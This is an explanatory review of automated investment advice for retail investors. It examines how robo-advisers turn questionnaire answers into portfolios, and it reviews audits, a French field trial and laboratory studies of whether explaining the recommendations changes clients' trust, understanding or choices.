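# Explainability and personalisation in automated investment advice for retail investors

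## How automated investment advice works, and why personalising it can make it harder to explain

A robo-adviser is a service that recommends or manages an investment portfolio by algorithm, with little or no human involvement. Most of its clients are retail investors, who invest their own money and have more legal protection than professionals. The first commercial services, including Betterment and Wealthfront, appeared in the United States between about 2008 and 2012 (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, *Agentic AI*, 2026). Fully automated American services charged 0.25% to 0.50% of the client's money a year, while human advisers rarely charged less than 0.75% and sometimes charged 1.5% (Bianchi and Brière, *Robo-Advising*, 2021). Robo-advisers also accepted smaller accounts. Bank of America, for example, required $25,000 from clients who wanted a private adviser and $5,000 from those who used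 the algorithm.

A saver might reasonably want such a service to give advice that suits their circumstances, with reasons they can understand. Personalisation is the degree to which a recommendation changes with facts about the individual client. Explainability is the degree to which the firm can give the reasons for a recommendation truthfully, in a form the client can understand and use. A service could give every client the same portfolio with a clear leaflet explaining it, or give each client a unique portfolio that nobody, perhaps including the firm, can explain. Whether more personalisation has to mean less explainability depends on how the service turns the client's answers into a portfolio.

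### From questionnaire to portfolio

The client starts with an online questionnaire. *Trust me, I am a Robo-advisor* (Scherer and Lehner, 2022) examined 16 German services in June 2021. All of them asked how much the client wanted to invest, 15 asked for how long, 13 asked about monthly income and 12 asked about the purpose of the money. Nearly all also asked about risk, often by having clients rate their own willingness to take it. Firms have a legal reason to ask, because they must check that the advice is suitable, meaning that it fits the client's knowledge, finances, objectives and tolerance for loss.

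An algorithm then turns the answers into a risk profile, a score or category that sets how much investment risk the service recommends. Some services calculate it by simply adding up points. In Europe, a client who says they are willing to take risks but does badly on the financial knowledge questions will typically get a lower risk profile.

The firm uses the profile to choose a portfolio, usually from a handful of model portfolios that range from mostly bonds to mostly shares. An investor in category four, for example, gets portfolio four. The portfolios are made up of exchange-traded funds, which are cheap funds that typically track a whole market index and trade like a single share.

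The service then rebalances the portfolio when price changes alter its mix of assets. Suppose a client holds 60% shares and 40% bonds, and shares rise by 30% while bond prices stay the same. Shares now make up 66% of the portfolio, which is more risk than the client's profile allows, so the service sells some shares and buys bonds until the split is back to 60/40. Some American services also sell funds that have lost value and buy similar ones to reduce the client's tax bill.

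The theory behind most model portfolios goes back to a 1952 paper by the economist Harry Markowitz and is based on diversification. Two investments might each have returns that swing by 20% a year (the standard deviation). If those swings are unrelated, a portfolio split equally between the two swings by only about 14%, because they seldom have their worst years together. The portfolio's expected return is still the average of the two, so diversifying lowers the saver's risk without lowering the expected return.

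Markowitz's mean-variance rule turns this into a procedure. Among all possible mixes, it picks the one with the highest expected return after a penalty for risk. In symbols, the adviser chooses $w$ to maximise

$$w^\top \mu \;-\; \frac{\gamma}{2}\, w^\top \Sigma\, w$$

Here $w$ lists the share of the money in each fund, $\mu$ lists the funds' expected returns, and $\Sigma$ is a table of how much each fund's returns vary and how much the funds' returns vary together. $\gamma$ is the client's risk aversion. If the adviser expects shares to earn 4 percentage points a year more than a safe account, with a standard deviation of 20%, the rule puts half the money in shares for a client with a $\gamma$ of 2 and a quarter for one with a $\gamma$ of 4.

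Only $\gamma$ differs from one client to the next, and the firm gets it from a few answers on a web form. The firm estimates the returns and how much they vary, and uses the same estimates for everyone. A more ambitious adviser could also account for the client's job, house, debts and pension, as portfolio theorists have long recommended.

### What counts as an explanation

A firm could explain its model by publishing the formula above with all its estimates, but this would not tell a particular client why she holds 40% in shares. To explain her recommendation, the firm could show how the portfolio would have changed had she answered a question differently. Bianchi and Brière use "explainability" for both kinds of explanation, and they doubt that full disclosure of the model helps a novice much. They would prefer firms to tell clients in which economic conditions the algorithm is likely to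 do badly.

An interpretable model is simple enough that its own rules serve as the explanation, as with a scorecard that adds two points for a long horizon. For a complex model, a separate method can produce a post-hoc explanation after the model has given its output. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025) describes the usual methods. SHAP splits a single output into contributions from each input. LIME fits a simple model that imitates the complex one for cases close to the one being explained. Both yield feature-based explanations, which list the client characteristics that drove the recommendation. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to change for the result to be different.

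Post-hoc explanations can misdescribe how the model works. Some firms now use a language model to turn SHAP's numbers into prose, which can be fluent but have little to do with the calculation. Even an accurate explanation can be useless if its audience can't understand it. One banker told Evite and colleagues that nobody on the business side of the bank could follow the SHAP charts, so the banker translated them by hand into categories the team already knew. Retail investors are unlikely to do better than these finance professionals.

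Even a good explanation may lead clients to trust the service, or to accept its advice and invest, without helping them understand it. In one laboratory experiment that Bianchi and Brière review, participants chose between a human fund manager and an algorithm. When the fees differed, 80% chose the cheaper one, so their acceptance had nothing to do with how either worked. In another, every participant followed a robot's directions in an emergency, though half had just watched the same robot guide people badly. Gamba and colleagues cite research in which feature-based explanations sometimes raised users' trust without improving their understanding. Regulators should want appropriate reliance, which means that clients follow good advice and reject bad advice. Firms can't measure this by counting only sign-ups.

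### Why the two aims can conflict, and why they need not

The most obvious source of conflict is the number of inputs. One sentence can explain advice that depends on two answers, but if the advice depends on twenty, the firm must either recite a long list or mention only a few, which makes the explanation not quite true. Bianchi and Brière cite experiments in which people found an algorithm easier to interpret, and its mistakes easier to correct, when it used only a few features.

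How the system turns inputs into a portfolio also affects how easily its advice can be explained. In a scorecard, each answer moves the result by a fixed amount, but in a fuller portfolio model the effect of one fact depends on the others. Ten more years of work might justify more shares for a civil servant and fewer for a stockbroker, whose bonus shrinks when the market falls. Bianchi and Brière stress that the best portfolio is usually very sensitive to quantities that nobody can estimate well, so a small error in an input can produce an extreme mix. If an investor asks why the system recommended 83% in shares, an honest answer might be that a slightly different estimate would have given 60%.

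Closer personalisation also needs more personal data. Scherer and Lehner suspect that clients would find questions about the household balance sheet intrusive and slow to answer. A firm can avoid asking them by linking to the client's other accounts or by inferring the missing information. Bianchi and Brière suggest that artificial intelligence could fill in missing traits such as risk aversion. This might well improve the portfolio, but the explanation would then rest on a trait that the client never declared, may not recognise and cannot easily check.

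Personalising advice does not have to make it harder to explain. Scherer and Lehner offer a warning example of a young government employee who dislikes risk and whose future salary, which is about as safe as a government bond, makes up 90% of her wealth. In theory, it can make sense for her to put all her savings in shares, because they would still be only a tenth of her total wealth. Scherer and Lehner ask whether she would understand this argument, and whether it would hold up in court after a crash. These are fair questions, but the reason fits in one sentence: "Your salary already works like a large holding of bonds, so your savings can take more risk." She can check that against what she knows about her job, while the standard service's explanation, "you scored four out of seven", gives her little to check.

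A reason tied to the client's own circumstances may be the clearest one available, provided that it actually drove the result. This works best when one or two facts about the client largely determine the portfolio, and badly when forty facts each shift it by half a point. There is some evidence that simple models can perform well. Evite and colleagues cite work on credit scoring in which interpretable models performed almost as well as more complex ones. However, credit scores can be checked against whether borrowers repay, and there is no equally clear test for a portfolio.

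Regulation also affects how firms balance fit and clarity. Evite and colleagues interviewed twenty finance professionals in 2025 and asked them to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed. Accuracy and compliance emerged as preconditions, ease of understanding as what then decides whether people use a system, and cost and speed as practical limits. Evite and colleagues call this a trilemma of accuracy, compliance and explainability, which seems a strong word for two fixed requirements and a third that adjusts around them. Their sample was small and mostly European, and it consisted of finance professionals rather than retail clients. Still, compliance does seem to be a separate aim, because it can require different choices from the other aims. Some interviewees reported that European bank supervisors would not allow black-box models in decision-making, which favours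 simple designs. Another described explainability as being "for the regulator mostly", and an explanation that satisfies an auditor may not help a saver.

### How personalised robo-advisers have been

Most of what researchers know about how these services work comes from surveys done between 2017 and 2021, and is now dated. In 2018 Beketov, Lehmann and Wittke published a survey of 219 services in 28 countries, of which only 73 disclosed their method. Of those 73, Bianchi and Brière report, 40% used mean-variance optimisation or a variant, 27% picked from a fixed grid of sample portfolios and 14% held constant weights. Using optimisation doesn't necessarily mean personalising the advice, since a firm can run the optimiser once for each of its five risk categories and give clients the resulting portfolios for years.

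Tertilt and Scholz, also in 2018, found that many of the questionnaires' questions had no effect on the recommendation, but they tried only a limited set of answers and varied one question at a time. Scherer and Lehner tested more thoroughly, using software to fill in the forms of their 16 German services in about 243,000 different ways. Twelve of the 16 services offered ten or fewer portfolios. The most influential question concerned risk aversion at twelve of the 16, and at hardly any service did more than three questions matter much. Two services collected eight pieces of information but based the share of equities entirely on attitude to risk. Offering more portfolios did not mean that a firm took more of the client's information into account. One firm offered more than 70, but a single risk question accounted for 89% of the variation in its advice.

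Scherer and Lehner think firms deliberately offer familiar-looking portfolios because clients trust what matches their own ideas about investing. They may be right, but the data cover only what the services recommended, and low cost or fear of lawsuits would produce the same pattern. The German algorithms at least responded consistently to the few answers they used, whereas a study of about 10,000 human advisers in Canada, described by Bianchi and Brière, found that clients' characteristics explained only 12% of the differences in how much risk clients took, and the identity of the adviser explained more.

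Firms that are each consistent may still disagree with one another. Boreiko and Massarotti (2020), in *Risk Profiles and Robo-Advised Portfolios*, completed the questionnaires of 53 American and German services for three invented clients in 2019.

| Invented client | Average share in equities | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 35% | 0% | 100% |
| Moderate | 56% | 14% | 100% |
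| Aggressive | 73% | 18% | 100% |

The same "moderate" man of 48 could therefore be advised to put 14% of his money in equities or all of it, depending on which website he used. The test may account for some of this spread, because the man was saving for retirement but had a horizon of three to five years, and services could resolve that inconsistency in different ways. But Boreiko and Massarotti also found that the risk category explained only 28% of the variation in recommended equities. Adding the service's country, the number of portfolios it offered and the make-up of its fund menu raised this to 58%, and services whose menus leaned towards equity funds recommended more equities. A truthful explanation of why one client was advised to hold 100% equities might therefore have to mention that the service offers mostly equity funds, as well as describing the client's characteristics.

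Secrecy was a bigger obstacle to explaining these services than complexity. In *Machine Learning in Automated Asset Management Processes 4.1*, Becker, Beketov and Wittke were surprised to find that machine learning was still at the development stage in robo-advice worldwide. The methods were mostly simple, and firms mostly kept them private. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) describes services that increasingly add machine learning and chatbots, but reports that most still feed questionnaire answers into a standard optimisation method and adjust for broad differences in risk tolerance and investment horizon. Gamba and colleagues, writing in August 2026, still rely on the audits of 2018 to 2020 for evidence on how the questionnaires work.

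The newest audit tests general-purpose language models instead. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the profiles of 800 real American households, including age, education, income and wealth, and asked what share of each household's savings should go into stocks. They then changed only the answer to a question about risk, replacing it with the one the same person had given two years later. The recommended share shifted by an average of 10 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model, and by 24 to 35 points among households whose two answers differed. The models could recommend any percentage rather than having to choose from a fixed set of portfolios. Yet in a further test on 100 households, two of the seven recommended no stocks for every client who chose 0 on a ten-point risk scale, whatever the client's age, wealth or investment horizon.

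## A French robo-adviser with nine standard portfolios, and a field trial of explaining them

A robo-adviser that scores its clients by a fixed rule and offers only a few portfolios should be among the easiest to explain. In *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices*, Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi (2026) tested whether explaining such a service changes what its clients do. They ran a randomised trial on the live website of a leading French firm, which they agreed not to name. The trial covered the firm's main product, *assurance-vie*, a life-insurance contract that works as a tax-efficient savings plan.

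### How the service works

A new client fills in a questionnaire about their goals, how long they want to invest, how soon they might need the money, their attitude to risk and their knowledge of finance. They also give their income, wealth, capacity to save and the amount they want to invest initially. The algorithm gives each answer a predefined weight and combines the answers into a score from 2 to 10. Small changes in the answers do not always change the score proportionally, so it is not a simple sum of points. The firm's designers can read the whole rule and see how it produces any score, so the model is interpretable to them, but clients ordinarily see only the result.

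Turning the score into a portfolio is even simpler, because each score has one fixed mix of assets. Part of the money goes into the "euro fund", which protects the client's capital but offers a limited return, and the rest goes into exchange-traded funds.

| Score | Euro fund | Bond funds | Share funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 20% | 40% | 40% |
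| 6 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 7 | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| 8 | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| 9 | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Suppose a client with €10,000 scores 8. The service recommends €7,000 in shares and €3,000 in bonds. Before signing, she can open a "Modify" panel that shows the other portfolios side by side. She picks 10, and all €10,000 goes into shares. If shares then fall by 40% while bonds hold their value, she will have €6,000 instead of €7,200.

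Under the mean-variance rule, if shares have the same return and risk as in the earlier example and bonds count as safe, a portfolio with 70% in shares suits an investor with a risk aversion of about 1.4, and one with 100% in shares suits an investor with a risk aversion of 1. In effect, she has told the firm that she is less cautious than her questionnaire result implied.

The steps between portfolios are uneven. Moving from portfolio 2 to portfolio 3 adds 5 percentage points of shares, while moving from 9 to 10 adds 20. A client whose ideal portfolio is 90% shares has to settle for 80% or 100%, and portfolio models can estimate how much worse off this leaves the client.

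### The trial

For 105 days the firm randomly assigned each user to one of two versions of the page that presents the recommendation. One version showed the score and the portfolio without explanation. The other added a bar chart of the factors behind the score, including the client's investment horizon, need for ready money, attitude to risk and financial situation. Users who went through the process more than once saw the same version each time. In all, 3,856 people signed 4,645 contracts, 2,291 after seeing the chart and 2,354 without seeing it. Their average age was 38, and the firm classed 87% as having little financial experience.

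Clients accepted the recommended score in 55.26% of contracts with the chart and 54.63% without it. The p-value was 0.666, so if the chart had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about two times in three. A rough calculation from these figures, treating the contracts as independent, gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −2 to +3.5 percentage points. The trial was large enough to show that the chart almost certainly did not raise acceptance by ten points, though it may have raised it by two.

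Clients overruled the algorithm in 2,093 contracts, choosing more risk in 1,645 of them and less in 448. Between 80% and 90% accepted a recommended score of 2 to 6, but fewer than half accepted an 8 and fewer than 40% accepted a 9. Among those who rejected an 8, 72% of clients with the chart and 74% of those without it went straight to 10. Clients therefore chose a 10 in roughly 420 of the 1,120 contracts for which the algorithm recommended an 8. Boulu-Reshef and colleagues suspect that many of these people wanted an all-share portfolio before they started, which would make the recommendation largely irrelevant to them, with or without a chart.

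On average, the chart changed neither the direction nor the size of these moves. The one possible exception was among desktop users who chose a safer portfolio than the recommended one: those with the chart went about 0.4 of a step further down. Boulu-Reshef and colleagues discount this effect because it loses significance in models that account for whether the client had used the platform before. This check is weaker than it sounds, because the coefficients in those models refer to all clients or to returning clients, not to desktop users as a whole. Even without this check, though, one significant result in a subgroup of fewer than 448 contracts would be weak evidence.

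The chart did not reliably affect engagement either. Users who saw it went through the process, opened the "Modify" panel and tried other scores about as often as those who didn't. At least half of all users never opened the panel.

The device and the client's experience predicted acceptance much better than the chart did. The odds of accepting were about 37% higher on a phone than on a computer, so a client with an even chance of accepting on a computer would have about a 58% chance on a phone. Phone users also opened the panel and tried other scores less often. Comparing portfolios may be inconvenient on a small screen, or people who sign up by phone may be less inclined to explore alternatives. The firm did not assign devices at random, so the trial can't separate these explanations. First-time users had 39% higher odds of accepting than returning users, although they opened the panel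 and tried other scores more often.

### What the chart left out

The bars in the chart showed averages for all clients with the same score. Two clients who scored 9 would therefore see the same chart, even though one could have a very long horizon and a moderate appetite for risk, and the other a shorter horizon and a great appetite for risk. Neither could learn from it which of their own answers had mattered, or what would have changed their score.

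The firm could have given clients a counterfactual explanation instead, such as "If you had planned to invest for five years instead of fifteen, you would have scored 6." The trial therefore provides little evidence about explanations that use the client's own answers.

The chart may also have been hard to read. Boulu-Reshef and colleagues describe the length of each bar as the importance of a factor, but the labels along the axis described the factor itself, such as "short-term" and "long-term" for the horizon. A long bar could mean that the horizon counted for a lot, or that the typical client invests for a long time. Nobody asked the clients which they took it to mean, because the trial measured acceptance and not understanding. (The Robex experiment, by contrast, put explanations required by insurance law in front of non-experts.)

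Acceptance is also a poor measure of appropriate reliance. The client who moves from 8 to 10 might be correcting a questionnaire that underestimated her, or she might be chasing last year's returns. A good explanation might move clients in both directions and leave the average unchanged, but there is little sign that this happened here, since acceptance was almost identical in the two groups at most scores. When Boulu-Reshef and colleagues used machine learning to look for kinds of client who responded differently, the estimated effect was only 4 to 5 percentage points even in the most responsive fifth of contracts.

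A more serious limit is that the data cover only people who signed a contract. The firm did not allow the researchers to disclose how many users started the process. If the chart put some people off, or persuaded hesitant ones to sign, the acceptance rate among signers would not show it. The two versions produced similar numbers of contracts, which suggests that any such effect was not large, provided that the firm split its users evenly. The firm's conditions also prevented the researchers from registering their analysis in advance. This matters more for the desktop result than for the main one, which was null, because researchers who search their data for something to report seldom choose a null result.

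In *Explaining Algorithms*, Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026) surveyed representative samples of adults in France, Germany and Italy about six algorithmic systems, in finance and other fields. Adding a non-technical explanation to a neutral description modestly raised people's stated willingness to let the system decide. The respondents had nothing at stake in their answers, whereas the French clients would have had to give up a portfolio they wanted.

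A different kind of explanation also had no detectable effect in South Korea. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 members of workplace pension plans to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven products. Participants then saw either an aggressive or a cautious portfolio generated by a language model, and could revise their choice. Half also read a short paragraph on how the recommended portfolio balanced return against stability. Participants' final portfolios reflected 41% of the difference between the aggressive and cautious advice with the paragraph, and 32% without it (p = 0.179). This result is less informative than the French one, because a sample of 400 is too small to rule out a fairly large effect.

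The Korean data do support the suspicion that investors' existing opinions make them less willing to follow advice. 27% of participants thought that their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the recommended one, but only 3% had such a portfolio. Those who were wrong about this moved about 14% of the way from their own portfolio to the recommended one, while the others moved 26%. Choi and colleagues asked the question after participants had made their decision, so some participants may have been justifying their choice.

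### A game in which explanations helped after a mistake

An earlier experiment looks more favourable to explanations. For *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, Ben David, Resheff and Tron (2021) recruited 449 Americans on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants ran an imaginary lemonade stand for two weeks of game time. Each day they saw the price of lemons and a weather forecast that was right 80% of the time, then decided how many cups to make. They earned coins worth two US cents each.

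From the third day, an adviser suggested a number of cups after the player had chosen one, and the player could switch to it. The quality of the advice did not differ between groups, but its label did:

- One group heard that the advice came from a human expert.
- A second group heard only that it came from an algorithm.
- A third group also read that the algorithm used several years of data from lemonade stands.
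- A feature-based label added that it used the player's own previous sales and market demand.
- A performance label left out those features and gave the recommendation "with 90 percent certainty".

On the first day of advice, 73% of players with the performance label followed the recommendation, compared with an average of 57% for the other labels. The feature-based label made no significant difference. That first day is the closest parallel to the French trial, in which clients saw a chart of features and chose a portfolio before they had any experience of its performance. In both studies, listing features did not raise uptake at that stage.

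The difference between the groups appeared after the algorithm gave bad advice. The advice was perfect for four days, and average uptake rose to 85.5%. On the seventh day, the algorithm recommended ten cups and nobody bought any. The next day, uptake fell by 41% among players who had no explanation, but by only 16% among those with the feature-based label and 21% among those with the performance label. Both labels seem to have protected the algorithm's reputation after the failure. The French trial could not have detected this effect because it ended when clients signed. An equivalent test would compare how many clients in each group sold their shares after a market crash.

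There are good reasons to be cautious about the game's results. Ben David and colleagues compared several labels on several days, and the p-values for both results after the failure were between 0.04 and 0.05, so one or both could be chance. The feature-based label was also less informative than its name suggests, since it listed the kinds of data used but not how they had affected the number of cups. Unlike pension savers, players could learn within a day whether the advice was right. The label that worked best at the start would also be hard for an investment adviser to use honestly, because no one can give an accuracy rate for "70% in shares" as they could for a lemonade sales forecast that is right nine times out of ten.

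Players who received explanations were also willing to pay more for further advice, an average of 1.77 coins compared with 1.01 for players who had the algorithm without explanations. The difference is worth about one and a half cents.

General reassurance about an algorithm's quality had less effect in another online experiment. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance. Some read that a reliable agency had certified their robo-adviser, and others that a mathematical proof guaranteed it would consider their preferences. Neither assurance had much effect on trust or on the amount invested. Learning whether the investment had succeeded changed trust substantially, which fits the pattern in the lemonade game.

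The biggest change in the lemonade game came on day 11, when players gained an "autopilot" button that let the algorithm decide without showing them its recommendation. Uptake jumped to 94%, an increase that had little to do with explanations.

### Advice compared with default implementation

Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026), in *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, studied this effect directly by comparing an algorithm that only advises with one that invests unless the client objects. They recruited 1,000 people in the UK, of whom 742 took part in a ten-week investment experiment. Participants each started with £50 of experimental money, and the researchers paid 100 of them, chosen at random, the final value of their portfolios.

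Participants first chose one of five lotteries, and the algorithm used this choice to place them in one of five risk categories. Like the French service, it recommended the same portfolio to everyone in a category. A control group invested without help. An advice group saw the recommended portfolio each week and had to enter it themselves if they wanted it. In a default group, the algorithm invested the money each week, but participants could overrule it. The only explanation the advice and default groups received was that the algorithm took account of their personal preferences.

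The safe asset, A, lost 10% a week. For every £100 invested, asset B returned £280 in one of three equally likely outcomes and £10 in the other two. From week four, participants could also buy asset C, which had the same payoffs but returned £280 in a different outcome. Splitting £100 equally between B and C therefore returned £145 in two of the three outcomes and £10 in the third. This has the same expected value as B alone with less risk, so a risk-averse investor who buys either should buy both in equal amounts.

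| | Control | Advice | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from poor choices | £10.00 | £5.37 | £2.55 |
| Weeks with rebalancing in the right direction | 19% | 40% | 90% |
| B and C held in roughly equal amounts | 22% | 48% | 95% |
| Everything in the safe asset in week 10 | 38.65% | 25.21% | 0.41% |

The first row shows the certainty-equivalent loss, which is how much less a person's own strategy was worth to them, in guaranteed money, than the best strategy for their risk category. It is given in pounds over the whole experiment. Unexplained advice roughly halved this loss, and default implementation roughly halved it again. However, the prospect of an algorithm did not attract more people to the experiment, as about 80% of each group gave their email address to sign up for the ten weeks.

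Some of these results follow from the experiment's design. Lambrecht and colleagues measured losses against the portfolio the algorithm recommended, so anyone who always followed it would have a loss of zero. People in the default group got that portfolio automatically if they did nothing. The experiment shows how strongly defaults affect what people hold, but a default would influence passive clients about as much if the algorithm had misjudged their attitude to risk. A firm that wants clients to follow its recommendations, good or bad, has more to gain from making them the default than from explaining them.

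Defaults work better in some settings than in others. The French firm's recommendation was already a mild default, since clients got it unless they opened the panel and chose something else. Even so, 45% of contracts departed from it. Those clients were making a single decision about their own savings, and many apparently knew what they wanted. Lambrecht's participants, by contrast, had to return every week for ten weeks, and only 36% of the control group did so in the last week.

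Even in the default group, some participants overruled the algorithm and made themselves worse off. From week seven they could buy asset D, which returned £120 for every £100 in two of the three outcomes and £36 in the third. A mix of 40% A, 30% B and 30% C did better in every outcome, returning £123 and £42 respectively, but D looked attractive beside any other single asset, and the default group put about 4% to 7% of its money into it. One participant wrote to the researchers that "Asset D is clearly the most attractive of the choices" and promised to keep overruling the algorithm until it agreed. The algorithm gave only its recommended percentages. A sentence comparing D with the better mix would have given this investor a reason they could check with simple arithmetic.

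## Robex: explanations required by insurance law, tested on non-experts

*Assurance-vie*, the product in the French field trial, is legally an insurance contract, and French insurance law requires its sellers to justify their advice. *Article L522-5 of the French Insurance Code*, as translated by French Business Law, requires the seller to set out in writing the client's stated needs and "the reasons justifying the appropriateness of the proposed contract". To do so, the seller must ask about the client's finances, investment goals and financial knowledge. A seller that provides a personalised recommendation service must also explain why one contract or investment option suits the client better than others, particularly given the client's risk tolerance and capacity to bear losses.

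The seller must therefore connect the portfolio to facts about the client, not just provide a leaflet describing it. In practice, this means giving a feature-based explanation. A human adviser can do this in conversation, but an online service has to automate it. The ACPR, France's banking and insurance supervisor, wrote in *La motivation du conseil par les robo-advisors* (2023) that the reasons robo-advisers gave were sometimes unclear or too generic. It worked with the engineering school Télécom Paris to study whether automated reasons help clients make the informed decision that the law intends. Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell (2023) published the results in *Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts*.

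### What novices and supervisors wanted

The researchers built a simplified robo-adviser called Robex, short for "explainable robo-adviser" in French. They based it on interviews with the ACPR's life-insurance supervisors, then refined it with six experts in consumer protection and five novice users.

According to the slides *Quel degré de contrôle* (Bertrand, 2023), supervisors and novices had different concerns. The supervisors thought mainly about risk. They considered the existing tools too complex even for the intermediaries who sell the contracts, and they saw feature-based explanations as a good match for the legal duty. The novices worried about whether they could understand the advice, how little they knew about finance and how hard it was to stay engaged. Feature-based explanations list the client's characteristics, which addresses the supervisors' concerns much more directly than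 the novices'.

Robex's model was simple. Bertrand's *Towards Informed Decision-making* presents an early design with eight inputs: the amount to invest, its share of the client's financial wealth, the goal, the investment horizon, risk aversion, financial knowledge, experience and age. Each answer carried a coefficient that fed into a risk score. Robex then recommended one of five fictional plans with different levels of risk. Like the French firm's scoring rule, this model is interpretable, at least to its designers, so if clients failed to understand its advice, the algorithm's complexity was probably not the reason.

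### Good and bad advice, with and without reasons

The researchers recruited 256 people, most of them financial novices, through Lucid, a platform that pays people to take part in surveys. Participants answered Robex's questionnaire and received a recommendation. For half of them, Robex used the algorithm developed with the experts. For the other half, it deliberately recommended a plan that was too risky or too cautious for the person. Within each half, the researchers divided participants among four versions of the page, which made eight groups of 32:

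- A control group received no explanation of why the plan suited them.
- A second group saw a graphic linking their characteristics to the level of risk.
- A third saw a similar graphic in which they could change some answers, such as the amount or the goal, and watch the recommendation change.
- A fourth read the same information as the graphic, written as a conversation by text message.

All eight groups, including the controls, saw descriptions of the plan and definitions of terms, so the experiment measured the effect of adding reasons to a page that already explained the product.

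Participants then said whether the plan seemed suited to their situation. Because the researchers knew which advice was bad, they could measure appropriate reliance, which was not possible in the French field trial. Three questions tested whether participants understood the recommendation: how much of the plan was in the euro fund, how risky it was on a scale of 1 to 5, and what is special about a euro fund. Three more tested whether they understood the explanation, such as which characteristic had carried the most weight. Participants also rated their trust, using statements such as "I think Robex acts in my best interest".

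Explanations did not significantly improve understanding of the recommendation or appropriate reliance. The text-message version raised trust, including trust in bad recommendations. Since it contained the same information as the graphic, the format must have made the difference. Bertrand suggests that people may find a conversation familiar or treat the system as more human, and adds that the graphics were more concise but sometimes hard to read. Gamba and colleagues, who cite this study, attribute the rise in trust to feature-based explanations generally, but the original researchers singled out the conversational ones.

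Participants who received a bad recommendation understood it less well than those who received a good one. This may be partly because people can guess the answers when the advice is good. A cautious person who assumes that her plan is low-risk will be right only if Robex has advised her well. Less educated participants, the kind of clients a duty to give reasons is supposed to help, had more trouble understanding bad recommendations but were more inclined to accept them.

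The samples were small for a study whose main result is an absence of effects. If about half of each group accepted the plan, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two groups of 32 is roughly 25 percentage points. Pooling the good and bad versions to compare the share of correct decisions gives 64 people per format and a margin of about 17 points. The French trial's margin for the effect of its chart on acceptance was about 3 points. Robex's explanations may well have helped by ten points without the researchers being able to detect it. The trust result also deserves some caution, because small samples tend to exaggerate the effects that reach significance, and Bertrand also flags differences with p-values of up to 0.07 in the slides. Participants did not invest real money.

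### Why more trust need not mean better decisions

The two can differ, as an invented example shows. A client has €6,000, nearly all her savings, and will need it in three years to buy a car. She dislikes losses, has never owned shares, and ticks "grow my savings" as her goal. Suppose plan 2 keeps 80% in the euro fund and 20% in shares, while plan 5 is entirely in shares. If shares fall by 40% and the euro fund holds its value, plan 2 leaves her with €5,520 and plan 5 with €3,600, which may not be enough for the car.

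A good adviser recommends plan 2 and writes: "You will need this money in three years and it is most of your savings, so we have kept most of it in the euro fund." A bad one recommends plan 5 and writes: "You want your savings to grow, and you have no money in risky products yet, so this plan can take more risk." Both messages are friendly and refer to her own answers. The second is accurate about her but leaves out the three years. To reject plan 5, she would have to notice the omission and know that the horizon matters more than the goal, which a novice probably doesn't know. If the message persuades her, she will trust the adviser more and make a worse decision.

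The same can happen across a whole group. Suppose that 100 clients use the service, of whom 50 receive good advice and 50 bad, and that a friendly explanation makes seven more people in each half accept. These figures are also invented:

| | No explanation | Friendly explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accept good advice | 35 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Accept bad advice | 25 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| Total who accept | 60 | 74 |
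| Total who decide correctly | 60 | 60 |

Acceptance would rise by 14 points, but the number of correct decisions would stay at 60, because seven more clients would accept good advice and seven more would accept bad advice. The firm might conclude from the rise in acceptance that its explanation works. If most of the firm's advice is good, an explanation that only makes clients more likely to accept advice will help more of them than it harms. But it does not protect those who receive bad advice, and the ACPR describes the law's purpose as protecting clients from unsuitable investments.

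### What people ask a robo-adviser to explain

Feature-based explanations may also answer a question that few novices ask. In *Explainable Robo-Advisors*, Naveed, Stevens and Kern (2022) held three focus groups with 13 people, of whom five had some experience of finance, four were researchers in human-computer interaction and four were ordinary users. Each group explored a replica of a German robo-adviser and wrote down what they wanted it to explain. Naveed and colleagues then sorted the 107 requests by type.

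| What the person wanted to know | Finance group | Interaction researchers | Ordinary users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a term or concept means | 17 | 23 | 11 | 51 |
| How their answers affected the result | 7 | 6 | 3 | 16 |
| How the system builds a portfolio | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| What data it uses, and what other users do | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| What to expect of the portfolio, and why it has this mix | 0 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
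| Whether it understood their answers as intended | 2 | 7 | 1 | 10 |

Almost half of the requests were for definitions. Ordinary users made 18 requests, of which 11 were for definitions and only three were about the link between their answers and the portfolio, which French law requires sellers to explain. There were only four ordinary users, too few to support a percentage, and everyone in the study had a university education. But the ordinary users' requests fit what Robex's novices said in interviews, and may help explain the null result. If novices mostly need to know what a euro fund is, and the control group's page already included definitions, adding the reasons would not have met their main need.

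One participant asked, "What if I understand small loss differently from you?" If she takes a small loss to mean 2% and the firm takes it to mean 15%, the error is in the input, and an accurate explanation of how her answers produced her score would not reveal it. A service could deal with this by showing the loss in euros when it asks the question.

When asked directly, participants did say they wanted reasons. Twelve of the 13 later rated how important different explanations were to them, from 1 to 5. An explanation of why the system had recommended the portfolio averaged 4.33, definitions 4.0 and a shared understanding of the client's answers 3.91, although these differences were not statistically significant. The participants also rated how well the replica had explained its recommendation. The finance group gave it 1.40, the interaction researchers 1.66 and the ordinary users 3.25. The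 ordinary users were much more satisfied with the same explanation than either group of specialists, though this is only suggestive with three to five people in each group. A firm that relied on customer satisfaction surveys could easily miss that its explanations were poor.

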